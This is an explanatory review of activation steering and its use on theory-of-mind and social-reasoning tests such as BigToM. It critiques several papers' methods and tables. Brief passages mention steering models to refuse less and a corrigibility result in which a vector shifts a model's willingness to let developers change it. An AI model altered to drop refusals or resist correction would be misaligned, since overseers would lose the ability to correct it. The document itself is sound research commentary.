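# Activation Steering at Selected Layers to Change Social Reasoning in Language Models

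## How steering works and how social reasoning is tested

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists over a series of steps, and ends with a probability for every word that could come next. To steer the model, the experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state at one of these steps as it runs, and the remaining steps continue from the altered state. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, do not change. Researchers have used the technique to make models more truthful or less ready to refuse requests. A smaller group of experiments has applied it to social tasks, such as working out what a character in a story believes, bargaining with a partner, or deciding how much money to give to a stranger. Most of that work uses open-weight models, whose weights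 anyone can download, because the method needs access to the model's internal state. These models typically have between 4 and 70 billion weights, well short of the strongest commercial systems.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a series of processing steps called layers, which researchers number from the input upward. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a common mid-sized design, based on Meta's Llama architecture, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.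 Processing a twenty-token prompt in such a model therefore produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream, and what it adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Steering depends on this property. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 enters the stream in the same way as layer 13's own output, so every later layer receives it, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

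After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the whole process in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole text. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

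Researchers who want to know what an activation contains often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used the standard kind, logistic regression. It multiplies the activation x by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(w·x + b)

In their case, the output was the probability that a given belief is true from a character's point of view. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not whether the model uses it.

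Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing it with the activation from another run and checking whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model then runs on the target prompt again, with the activation at one layer and one position replaced by its counterpart from the source run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts, but if it stays "Rome", the information was elsewhere.

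Each patching intervention needs a matching second prompt to take activations from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this practical drawback as their reason for moving on from patching to steering in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. A steering vector is a fixed direction, computed once, that the experimenter can add to the activations on any new prompt.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

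Arithmetic on a network's internal vectors predates chatbots. Researchers working on image generators had found a direction that corresponds to smiling, and in 2020 the Plug-and-Play Language Model used a separate classifier to shift a text model's activations. By 2022 researchers could extract steering vectors from a frozen language model, but each new vector required a separate run of numerical optimisation.

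Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, dropped the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, needs two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on each, records the activations at a chosen layer, subtracts one set from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model processes unrelated text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love. They also tried a vector for weddings at every layer of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights). At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

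A single pair gives a noisy steering vector, though, because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two words. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency, and whatever else the model has learned to associate with each word. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) objected that activation addition worked for some behaviours and not others and was sensitive to the prompt. They therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. This method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), has since become the usual starting point.

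A CAA pair consists of one multiple-choice question printed twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. Write pᵢ for the question in pair i, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ for the two answer letters, and aₗ for the activation at layer l at the position of the letter. With N pairs, the steering vector is

vₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ aₗ(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − aₗ(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻) ]

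Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so subtracting their activations removes most of the information about the question's subject. Averaging the differences across pairs then reduces the influence of quirks in individual questions. If the answer showing the behaviour were always option "A", however, the vector would partly encode the letter. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, therefore recommends shuffling the order of the options.

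The intervention itself is one line. If h is the state of the residual stream at the chosen layer, the model continues from

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number the experimenter sets. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it. Behind this lies an assumption, which the field calls the linear representation hypothesis, that a model encodes a concept such as honesty or generosity as a direction in the space of its activations.

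The assumption holds better for some concepts than for others. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 13 and measured the average probability it gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For corrigibility, here a willingness to let developers change the model, the probability was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added (α = 1) and 0.45 with it subtracted (α = −1). For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, it was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Steering gave little control over sycophancy, because adding and subtracting the vector both reduced it slightly.

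Inference-time intervention, a related method from the same year, trains a probe on every attention head (one of the several units that make up a layer's attention part). It then shifts only the heads whose probes best separate true statements from false ones (summarised in Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii's 2024 course notes *Steering*). The method doubled the model Alpaca's truthfulness score on a standard test, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In work on social reasoning, Zhu and colleagues also steer beliefs at attention heads, whereas CAA steers the residual stream.

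### Layer, strength and token positions

Every steering experiment requires choosing the layer at which to add the vector v, the value of α, and the tokens whose activations will change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports these choices more explicitly than most papers. It adds αv to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token position, and uses a run with α = 0 as the control. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between the steered and unsteered text must come from the change in α.

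At an early layer, the model may not yet have formed the concept that the vector represents, but at a late one, few layers remain to act on the change. In that experiment, steering at layer 40 left half the network to process the change. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Other researchers use probes or patching to choose the layer, and the different methods do not always lead to the same choice.

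Steering can be too weak or too strong. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model mathematically and then tested the predictions on eleven real ones. As the steering strength α rises, the probability of most words climbs to a peak and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it, so there is a middle range of α where the target words have become more likely and the output has not yet collapsed onto a handful of tokens. The peak also varies between prompts, which makes it hard to choose a single α for a whole test.

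Readers cannot compare α across papers without checking how each one scaled its vector. CAA does not rescale v, so α = 1 moves the state by the average difference between positive and negative examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* first scales v to length one, so α is the distance moved. Setting α = 4 could therefore move the state much further in one experiment than in the other.

Steering methods differ in which token positions they change. Activation addition adds its vector near the start of the text, while CAA adds one at every token after the user's prompt. Other experiments change only the last token of the prompt and rely on the effect carrying forward to later tokens. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering every generated token can be more effective but also damages the model's other abilities more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that most earlier work steered either a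 single position or all positions at the same strength, and proposes a strength that varies from token to token.

### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses invented numbers and only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic simple; real activations have thousands. Suppose a model has read a story about a barista and is about to say what she thinks is in her milk pitcher, "oat" or "almond". The correct answer is "oat".

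Let the state at the last token be h = (2, 1). Suppose also that two contrast pairs gave the activation differences (−0.4, 0.8) and (−0.6, 1.2). Their mean is the steering vector, v = (−0.5, 1). With α = 2 the new state is

h′ = (2, 1) + 2 × (−0.5, 1) = (1, 3)

Suppose the rest of the model is a single readout vector u = (−1, 0.5), which gives the score of "oat" minus the score of "almond". Before steering, this difference is (−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = −1.5. After steering, it is (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 0.5. With only two candidate words, softmax gives "oat" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the difference. Steering therefore raises the probability of "oat" from about 18% to about 62%, which changes the answer from "almond" to "oat".

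The size of the shift depends only on α and on how closely v and u align. Here u·v = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so each unit of α adds one point to the score, whatever the story. This would be harmless if "oat" were always the right answer, but tests of social reasoning include stories where it is wrong.

### Noor and the oat milk

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists have long studied it with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that is no longer true. In the best-known task, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to predict where Sally will look when she returns. A child who answers "in the box" has given the toy's actual location rather than the place where Sally believes it is.

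The classic stories are poor tests for language models because they may have appeared many times in the training data. Models that passed them in early studies often failed after trivial changes to the wording. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a larger set of stories called BigToM, which is now often used to test steering. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy with something else, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The model is then asked what Noor believes is in the pitcher.

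The right answer depends on one further sentence, which says whether Noor sees the swap. In the true-belief version she sees it and the right answer is almond milk, while in the false-belief version she doesn't and the right answer is oat milk. The rest of the story is identical in both versions.

The pairs come from a template, which lists the parts of such a story and how they cause one another: a setting, a desire, something the character perceives, the resulting belief, an event that changes the world, and the character's awareness or unawareness of that event. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part, and Gandhi and colleagues assembled the sentences into stories. They made 200 templates and drew 25 conditions from each, for 5,000 items in all. The conditions cover three kinds of question:

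- *Forward belief* runs from what Noor saw to what she believes.
- *Forward action* runs from what she saw to what she will do, with her belief as an unstated step in between.
- *Backward belief* runs from what she does to what she must have believed. This is the hardest, and human participants managed only 82% on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief one.

Some conditions also state Noor's original belief outright. Others replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, so the milk never changes.

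A score on one version alone means very little. A model that always names what is really in the pitcher gets every true-belief story right and every false-belief story wrong, while a model that fails to track the swap and always names the first milk mentioned does the reverse. Gandhi and colleagues therefore credit a correct false-belief answer only if the model also solved the true-belief version of the same story. In Zhu and colleagues' baseline test on the forward-belief questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct got 95% of true-belief stories right and 33% of false-belief stories. It got both versions of the same story right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97%, so these questions are hard for small open models but not for the strongest systems.

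The same point matters more when someone steers the model. In the same invented example, if the state after the true-belief version is (3, 1), its readout score is −2.5. The vector raises that score by one point per unit of α, as it does in the false-belief version.

| α | Probability of "oat" when Noor misses the swap (right answer: oat) | Probability of "oat" when Noor sees the swap (right answer: almond) | Both right? |
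|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 8% | no |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | no |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | yes |
| 3 | 82% | 62% | no |
| 4 | 92% | 82% | no |

α = 4 scores best in the table on false-belief stories alone, but only because it makes the model say "oat" whichever story it is given. The joint score is highest at α = 2, but even there the vector adds no information about Noor. It shifts a threshold so that the two states, which already differed, fall on opposite sides of it. A real model has many non-linear layers between the steered state and the answer, and these can turn one fixed vector into different shifts for different stories. An intervention that strengthened belief tracking would have to work in some such way.

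Passing both versions rules out a fixed preference for one answer, but a model could still answer Noor's story correctly by treating "does not see" as a cue for the first milk and "sees" as a cue for the second. The stories with an irrelevant event partly control for this shortcut, because in them Noor may see the musician while the milk is still oat. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that their items have similar syntax and that about 3% contain common-sense errors.

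### Negotiation, persuasion and sharing money

BigToM has the model read and choose between two answers, while other experiments make it a participant. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses NegotiationToM, in which two agents bargain over food, water and firewood. The model has to either identify what each agent believes, wants and intends, or write the next line. *CoSToM* also uses PersuasiveToM, which sets the same kinds of task for dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade the other. Writing the next line tests whether the model uses what it infers, because it may correctly infer that its partner wants firewood and then offer water.

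To test money-sharing, Zhang and colleagues mainly use the Dictator Game, in which the model receives 100 units of money and decides how many to give to an anonymous recipient who has no say. Unlike Noor's question, this one has no correct answer. Steering can make a model give more or less, but whether either change improves its social reasoning depends on how much one thinks the model should give.

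## Belief vectors on false-belief stories

Two research groups have steered open-weight models on BigToM stories like Noor's. Zhu and colleagues shifted the output of selected attention heads in two 7-billion-parameter models. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used CAA, which adds one steering vector to the residual stream at one layer. They tested it on twelve models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and reported much larger gains, of up to 56 percentage points. One or two of these results look solid, but problems in the paper's tables undermine many of the others.

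### What a probe can read

Both groups first checked whether a character's belief is present in the activations. They gave a model a story followed by a statement about what is in the pitcher, recorded the activations at the last token, and trained probes to predict two labels. The protagonist label indicates whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view, and the oracle label indicates whether it is true in the story.

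| Story | Statement | True for Noor? | True in the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

The oracle label depends only on the statement, so a probe could predict it by detecting whether the statement names the milk that the story mentioned last. The protagonist label depends on both the statement and whether Noor saw the swap. Neither fact alone nor any weighted sum of the two predicts this label, because seeing the swap makes one statement true and the other false. A linear probe can therefore read the protagonist label only if the model has combined the two facts.

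The results fit this difference in difficulty. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zhu and colleagues could read the oracle label from many attention heads. Most heads predicted the protagonist label no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

Bortoletto and colleagues trained their probes on the residual stream of Llama-2 at three sizes and six models from Pythia, a family with public training data. Each Llama-2 size came in a base version and a chat version further trained on instructions and human feedback. The probes could read the oracle label from the first layers in almost every model, and their accuracy reached 95% even in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. They could read the protagonist label only from the middle layers onward, with about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Chat training raised the best probe's accuracy more in smaller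 models, by 20 points in Llama-2-7B, 11 in the 13B model and 5 in the 70B model.

A probe with thousands of weights might memorise its training stories. To test for this, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. They also reduced each activation to its first few principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. These checks make memorisation unlikely, but they do not show that the model represents beliefs as such, since a model that had learned to pair "does not see" with the first milk would produce the same labels.

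Bortoletto and colleagues then reworded the prompts in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens in front of the statement.
- They added a second statement from an unrelated story, such as one about a water valve.
- They began the statement with "In the end".
- They stated Noor's original belief in the story.

Stating the original belief made the protagonist label easier to decode, while the other three changes generally made it harder. "In the end" should have helped, because it clarifies which moment the statement refers to. Accuracy on the oracle label barely fell, staying around 95% even with the unrelated statement. That change is a harsh test because the probe reads the last token, which in the printed example belongs to the unrelated statement instead of the sentence about Noor. The random tokens and "In the end" do not have this problem, so the brittleness is probably real.

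*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the probing results as evidence that a model distinguishes self from other, recognising that a character's belief differs from its own. However, the oracle label records what is in the pitcher rather than what the model believes, so the probes show only that the activations separate a fact in the story from what a character would think.

### Steering attention heads

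Both groups had reason to try steering because Llama-2-13B contained information that it made little use of when answering. A probe could read the right label from the model about 80% of the time, but the model answered only 52% of true-belief and 44% of false-belief questions correctly.

Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention (ITI), the method that others had developed to make models more truthful. It has four steps:

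1. Train one probe on each attention head in each layer.
2. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on validation data, and keep the best K.
3. For each of these heads, take the probe's weights as a direction θ, and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
4. While the model writes, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every new token, and leave the other heads alone.

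If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the attention part of that layer then produces

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ [ Attₕ(Pₕx) + α σₕ θₕ ]

Here Pₕ maps the stream into the smaller space in which head h works, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back. For heads outside the best K, θₕ is zero. Because Qₕ is linear, the extra term adds the fixed vector Qₕ(ασₕθₕ) to the residual stream. Like CAA, ITI therefore adds fixed vectors to the stream, but it spreads them over several layers and limits them to directions that the chosen heads can write to.

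Zhu and colleagues compared four kinds of direction. Two came from the separate probes, one pointing towards "true for the protagonist" and the other away from "true for the oracle". A third came from a probe trained to distinguish all four label combinations, and pointed towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". The fourth kind was random, as a control. The table gives the percentage of Forward Belief questions that each model answered correctly.

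| Direction | Mistral-7B: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek-7B: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Combined | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering Mistral towards the protagonist's belief had no effect, even though the direction came from a probe that could decode that belief. The combined direction doubled Mistral's false-belief accuracy and raised its joint score from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek, the same kind of direction raised false-belief accuracy by 27 points but lowered accuracy on the other version of the stories, so the joint score rose by only one point, less than with a random direction.

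Only the last row of the label table is "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". In that row, Noor has missed the swap and the statement names the original milk. Steering towards this combination may partly push the model to treat every story as a false-belief story. This is an inference, but it would help explain the lower true-belief scores in both models. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's loss to replies that did not follow the required answer format, which became more common as they increased α.

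Another experiment tested whether the directions carry over between tasks. With the Forward Belief direction, Mistral's joint score rose from 26% to 33% on Forward Action and from 16% to 22% on Backward Belief. A direction trained on Backward Belief itself reached 41% on that task. In DeepSeek, the Forward Belief direction raised the joint score from 31% to 37% on Forward Action but lowered it from 29% to 28% on Backward Belief.

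### One vector at one layer

Bortoletto and colleagues presented CAA as a simpler alternative to ITI. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so ITI requires 64 × 80 = 5,120 probes. CAA computes one average difference vector per layer, 80 in total, and the experimenter uses one at a time.

CAA saves less computation than one would expect from those figures. Each head in this model works with 128 numbers, so fitting its probe takes little computation compared with running a 70-billion-parameter model over the stories, which both methods require. CAA also still requires a search for a good layer and strength, and the steered model has to be run again for each combination.

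To build the vectors, Bortoletto and colleagues paired each Forward Belief story with a correct and an incorrect belief statement and averaged the differences. They scored each model by which answer it assigned the higher probability, so a badly formatted reply could not lower its score. They reused the Forward Belief vectors on the other two tasks. The table gives the percentage of stories for which each Llama-2 model got both versions right, before and after CAA.

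| Model | Forward Belief | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 44 → 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 → 57 | 37 → 53 | 55 → 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66 | 37 → 55 | 33 → 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91 | 38 → 54 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95 | 48 → 73 | 32 → 83 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89 | 52 → 60 | 52 → 80 |

ITI had a much smaller effect than CAA in the same tests. On Forward Belief, it took Llama-2-13B-chat from 47% to 59% and left Llama-2-70B at 78%. The comparison may favour CAA because the appendix lists only a strength for ITI, always 0, 10, 15 or 20, but both a strength and a layer for CAA, so Bortoletto and colleagues could try many more settings for CAA. They also describe only probes for a single label. If they steered along the protagonist direction from such a probe, they used the version of ITI that had failed in Mistral.

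### A different setting for each score

The appendix lists the layer and strength (α) behind every score, and these settings differ between columns even within one task. For Llama-2-7B-chat on Backward Belief, the true-belief score of 66% comes from layer 11 at α = 1, the false-belief score of 84% from layer 10 at α = 1.5, and the joint score of 57% from layer 0 at α = 1. Each score comes from a different intervention, and no single steered model is shown to reach both 66% and 84%.

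This would matter less if Bortoletto and colleagues had chosen the settings on separate stories. They used Zhu and colleagues' training stories to compute the vectors and their test stories to evaluate them, but they describe no third set for choosing layers and strengths. No score falls below the baseline, and in two cells the listed strength is zero, which means no steering, so the score equals the baseline. This pattern would be expected if they tried every setting, including zero, on the test stories and reported the best. The project's code page could have shown how they chose the settings, but they last updated it in August 2025, with a note reading "Under construction".

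A rough calculation shows how much this could inflate the results. The 13B models have 40 layers, and the appendix lists three non-zero strengths (1, 1.5 and 2), which makes 120 combinations. With BigToM's 200 templates, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If steering did nothing and the 120 scores varied independently, the best would be about nine points above the true value. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It could account for many of the single-digit gains, but not for a rise from 47% to 91%.

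The significance tests do not help separate the two, because they compare each chosen score with the baseline as if it had been the only one tried. Their results are also odd, since Llama-2-70B's one-point gain on true-belief actions counts as significant while Llama-2-13B-chat's 25-point gain on true-belief Backward Belief does not.

Choosing a layer and strength for each column also limits what the transfer results show. The vectors come from Forward Belief, but the reported scores depend on knowing which layer and strength to use for each task, and someone with a new task would not know this.

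The paper's strongest single result is for Llama-2-13B-chat on Forward Belief. All three scores come from the same setting, layer 12 at α = 1, so the columns can be compared directly. Steering raised true-belief accuracy from 84% to 97%, false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%, and the joint score from 47% to 91%. Unlike the attention-head steering of Mistral and DeepSeek, this intervention improved accuracy on both the true-belief and false-belief versions.

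### The scores 44 and 54

Without steering, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B all score exactly 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together, in all three tasks. The three scores can match only if a model passes both versions of some stories and fails both versions of the rest. Giving the same answer to both versions of every story would produce a joint score of zero, and random guessing would produce about 25%.

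A likely explanation is that these models always choose the same option letter. If "a" is the right answer for 44% of stories, and the right answer has the same letter in both versions of a story, then a model that always answers "a" would score 44% everywhere, and one that always answers "b" would score 56%. Unsteered Llama-2-7B-chat nearly matches the second score, with 56%, 56% and 55% on Forward Belief. ITI at its highest strength moved Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B from 44% in all nine columns to 54% in all nine, as if it had switched them from one letter to the other.

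This is an inference from the pattern of scores. The paper does not say how the options were ordered, its printed example uses the same order for both versions, and 44 and 54 add up to 98 rather than 100. Still, it seems unlikely that four models reached identical scores in nine columns by reasoning about the stories.

If the inference is right, the baseline for comparison is about 55%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Eight of the eighteen steered scores in the Llama-2 table lie between 53% and 57%, including all six for the 7B models. Some of the layers behind these scores also look like strange places to intervene on beliefs. Llama-2-7B's joint scores come from layers 0 and 2, before a probe can read the protagonist's belief. Llama-2-13B's joint score on Forward Action comes from layer 39, the last layer, after which the model does almost no further processing. Steering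 there could easily switch the model's answer from one letter to the other. The rise from 44% to 54% in Llama-2-7B is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning about beliefs.

### A control test that repeats another column

To show that steering does no harm, Bortoletto and colleagues applied CAA to BigToM's control stories, in which an irrelevant event replaces the swap. They report higher scores for all twelve models and conclude that CAA improves performance without making the models worse at control tasks.

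The scores reported for false-belief stories are the same as those in the true-belief column for Forward Belief. Llama-2-7B goes from 44% to 66% in both places, Llama-2-13B-chat from 84% to 97%, and Pythia-70M from 41% to 62%. All 24 scores match, as do all twelve layers and all twelve strengths. The duplication appears in both the published paper and the preprint by Bortoletto and colleagues.

Coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. The right answer is the new milk in the true-belief story and the original milk in the control story, so a bias towards either would raise one score and lower the other. More likely, the true-belief results ended up in the control table by mistake, or the control run used the true-belief stories. Either way, the table contains no independent evidence about control stories. CAA may well be harmless there, but nothing in the paper supports the claim that steering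 doesn't harm performance on them.

### How one vector could help with both versions

In the invented example with Noor's milk, setting α too high improved answers on false-belief stories but worsened them on true-belief ones. Llama-2-13B-chat improved on both kinds of story. Later work on how models store beliefs suggests one way this could happen.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026) uses prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue, but the cup is red, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks. Activation patching separated a slot that holds the colours from a router that selects whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. Patching the router switched the answer between the two without changing the stored colours. Patching the slot replaced the colour, whether the question was about belief or reality. Transfer between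 the two kinds of question scored 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B, where a score of 0.03 would mean no effect.

If a steering vector pushed such a router towards the character's belief, false-belief answers would improve and true-belief answers would not suffer, because in true-belief stories the belief matches the fact. One fixed vector could then raise both scores without carrying information about any particular story. Neither steering paper tested this, and Noor's story is harder than Anna's because it never states what Noor believes after the swap. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied a closer case in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with two characters who may not know what the other has done. They found a recurring algorithm that they call a lookback. The next section covers a follow-up on Google's Gemma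 models that examines what a belief vector changes inside the model.

### Why predicted actions improve less

Steering improved answers about what Noor believes much more than answers about what she will do. Llama-2-13B-chat gained 44 points on Forward Belief and 56 on Backward Belief, but only 16 on Forward Action. Its final Forward Action score of 54% is no better than a model would probably get by always choosing the same letter. Of the six Llama-2 models, only the 70B base model clearly exceeded that level on actions, scoring 73%.

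To predict Noor's action, the model has to combine her belief with what she wants. Much stronger models also lose accuracy at this extra step, even without steering. In Zhu and colleagues' baselines, the joint score of the 2023 version of GPT-4 falls from 97% on Forward Belief to 79% on Forward Action, and Claude's falls from 81% to 27%. GPT-3.5 gets 97% of true-belief actions right and 19% of false-belief ones. This may be because models pick the action best suited to the facts. The answer options have Noor either use the milk in the pitcher or fetch oat milk, which is what the customer asked for. After the swap, fetching oat milk suits the facts, but it is the right answer only if Noor saw the swap.

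The extra step cannot be the whole explanation, because steering helped most on Backward Belief, where the model also has to take an extra step and infer whether Noor noticed the swap. The vectors came from Forward Belief, which has the same question and the same two answer options as Backward Belief, while Forward Action has different ones. A vector built from correct and incorrect statements about milk may help a model choose between such statements but do little to help it choose between two things Noor might do.

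The wording probably doesn't explain everything either. Zhu and colleagues trained separate directions on stories paired with actions, and these worked about as well on Forward Action as the directions from Forward Belief. The action directions had joint scores of 31% in Mistral and 39% in DeepSeek, compared with 33% and 37% for the belief directions. This again suggests that the step from belief to action matters. Computing a CAA vector from pairs of actions and applying it to Llama-2-13B-chat would help separate the two explanations, but Bortoletto and colleagues took all their vectors from Forward Belief.

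## What changes inside a steered model

Higher scores on BigToM don't show how a steering vector changed the model's computation. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) compared the activations of Google's Gemma-3-4B with and without a CAA steering vector. Their data don't support their conclusion that steering improves belief tracking by strengthening the model's processing of emotion, and may not even show better belief tracking. Experiments that froze, replaced or deleted parts of a model's computation have produced stronger evidence about what one added vector can do.

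### Forty-five probes

Chulo and Joshi took a list of 45 "cognitive actions" from psychology, including questioning, perceiving emotion and generating hypotheses. For each action, they had Gemma-3-4B write 700 short first-person passages about everyday life, and they trained a probe to distinguish these passages from the rest.

Chulo and Joshi built the steering vectors from 752 training triplets taken from BigToM's Forward Belief stories, half of them true-belief and half false-belief. Each triplet contains a story with its question, a correct answer and an incorrect one. The vectors cover layers 14 to 30, but the paper doesn't report the steering strength or which of these layers were steered. They tested the model on 1,000 false-belief items, with the two answer options in random order.

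Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. To measure the internal changes, Chulo and Joshi counted the layers in which each probe detected its action, out of the eleven from layer 10 to layer 20. Steering increased the average count by 1.73 layers for perceiving emotion and 1.63 for generating hypotheses, and reduced it by 1.24 for questioning.

### A gain that stops short of chance

The steered model still scored slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing on these questions. The unsteered model clearly preferred the wrong answer, which in a false-belief story is the milk now in the pitcher. Mistral-7B had the same preference in Zhu and colleagues' baseline. Gemma's low starting score may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for a single letter. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that three small models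 scored close to the maximum on BigToM's tasks other than backward inference.

Better belief tracking would raise a score of 32.5%, but so would a vector that favours the outdated answer in every story. A vector that only disrupted the model would also raise the score, because answering at random or always picking "a" scores about 50%. True-belief scores could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Chulo and Joshi scored only false-belief items.

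In the reported counts, steering corrected 217 wrong answers, or 32% of them. The net gain was 142, so steering must also have spoiled 75 right answers, or 23% of them. A vector that switched answers indiscriminately would change both groups at about the same rate. If that rate were 23%, the net gain would have been 81 items, so indiscriminate switching could account for more than half of the improvement. The rest could come from better tracking or from a preference for the outdated answer.

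The test also gives little evidence that the vector works on new stories. BigToM has only 200 story templates, so 1,000 test items must reuse each one about five times on average. Chulo and Joshi describe no step that kept the training stories out of the test, and the two sets almost certainly overlap. The overlap probably didn't cause the gain, because one averaged vector could hardly store the answers to 200 stories.

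### What the emotion probes may have detected

A probe can respond to the steering vector itself. Suppose that a probe with weights w and constant b reads a state x, to which the experimenter has added αv. Its score before the final squashing step is

w·(x + αv) + b = (w·x + b) + αw·v

The last term is the same for every story. If v points partly along w, the probe's emotion score rises even if the model doesn't use the change. The residual stream carries the vector to later layers, where it can affect the probes too. Steering from layer 14 onwards cannot affect layers 10 to 13, so all the reported changes come from layers where the vector was present. Chulo and Joshi could have measured w·v or repeated the analysis with a random vector of the same length, but they report neither check.

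The probes may also not detect exactly what they are named for. Gemma wrote the training passages in the first person, while BigToM's stories are in the third person and mostly concern objects, not feelings. A probe for perceiving emotion might respond to any text about someone's mental states. Chulo and Joshi also appended "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is" before each reading, so the readings were taken on a different prompt from the one that produced the model's answers.

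The sizes of the changes differ between the abstract and the results section:

| Probe | Change in abstract (layers) | Change in results section (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotion | +2.23 | +1.73 |
| Valuing emotion | +2.20 | +0.85 |
| Questioning | −0.78 | −1.24 |
| Convergent thinking (finding the single best solution) | −1.59 | −1.13 |

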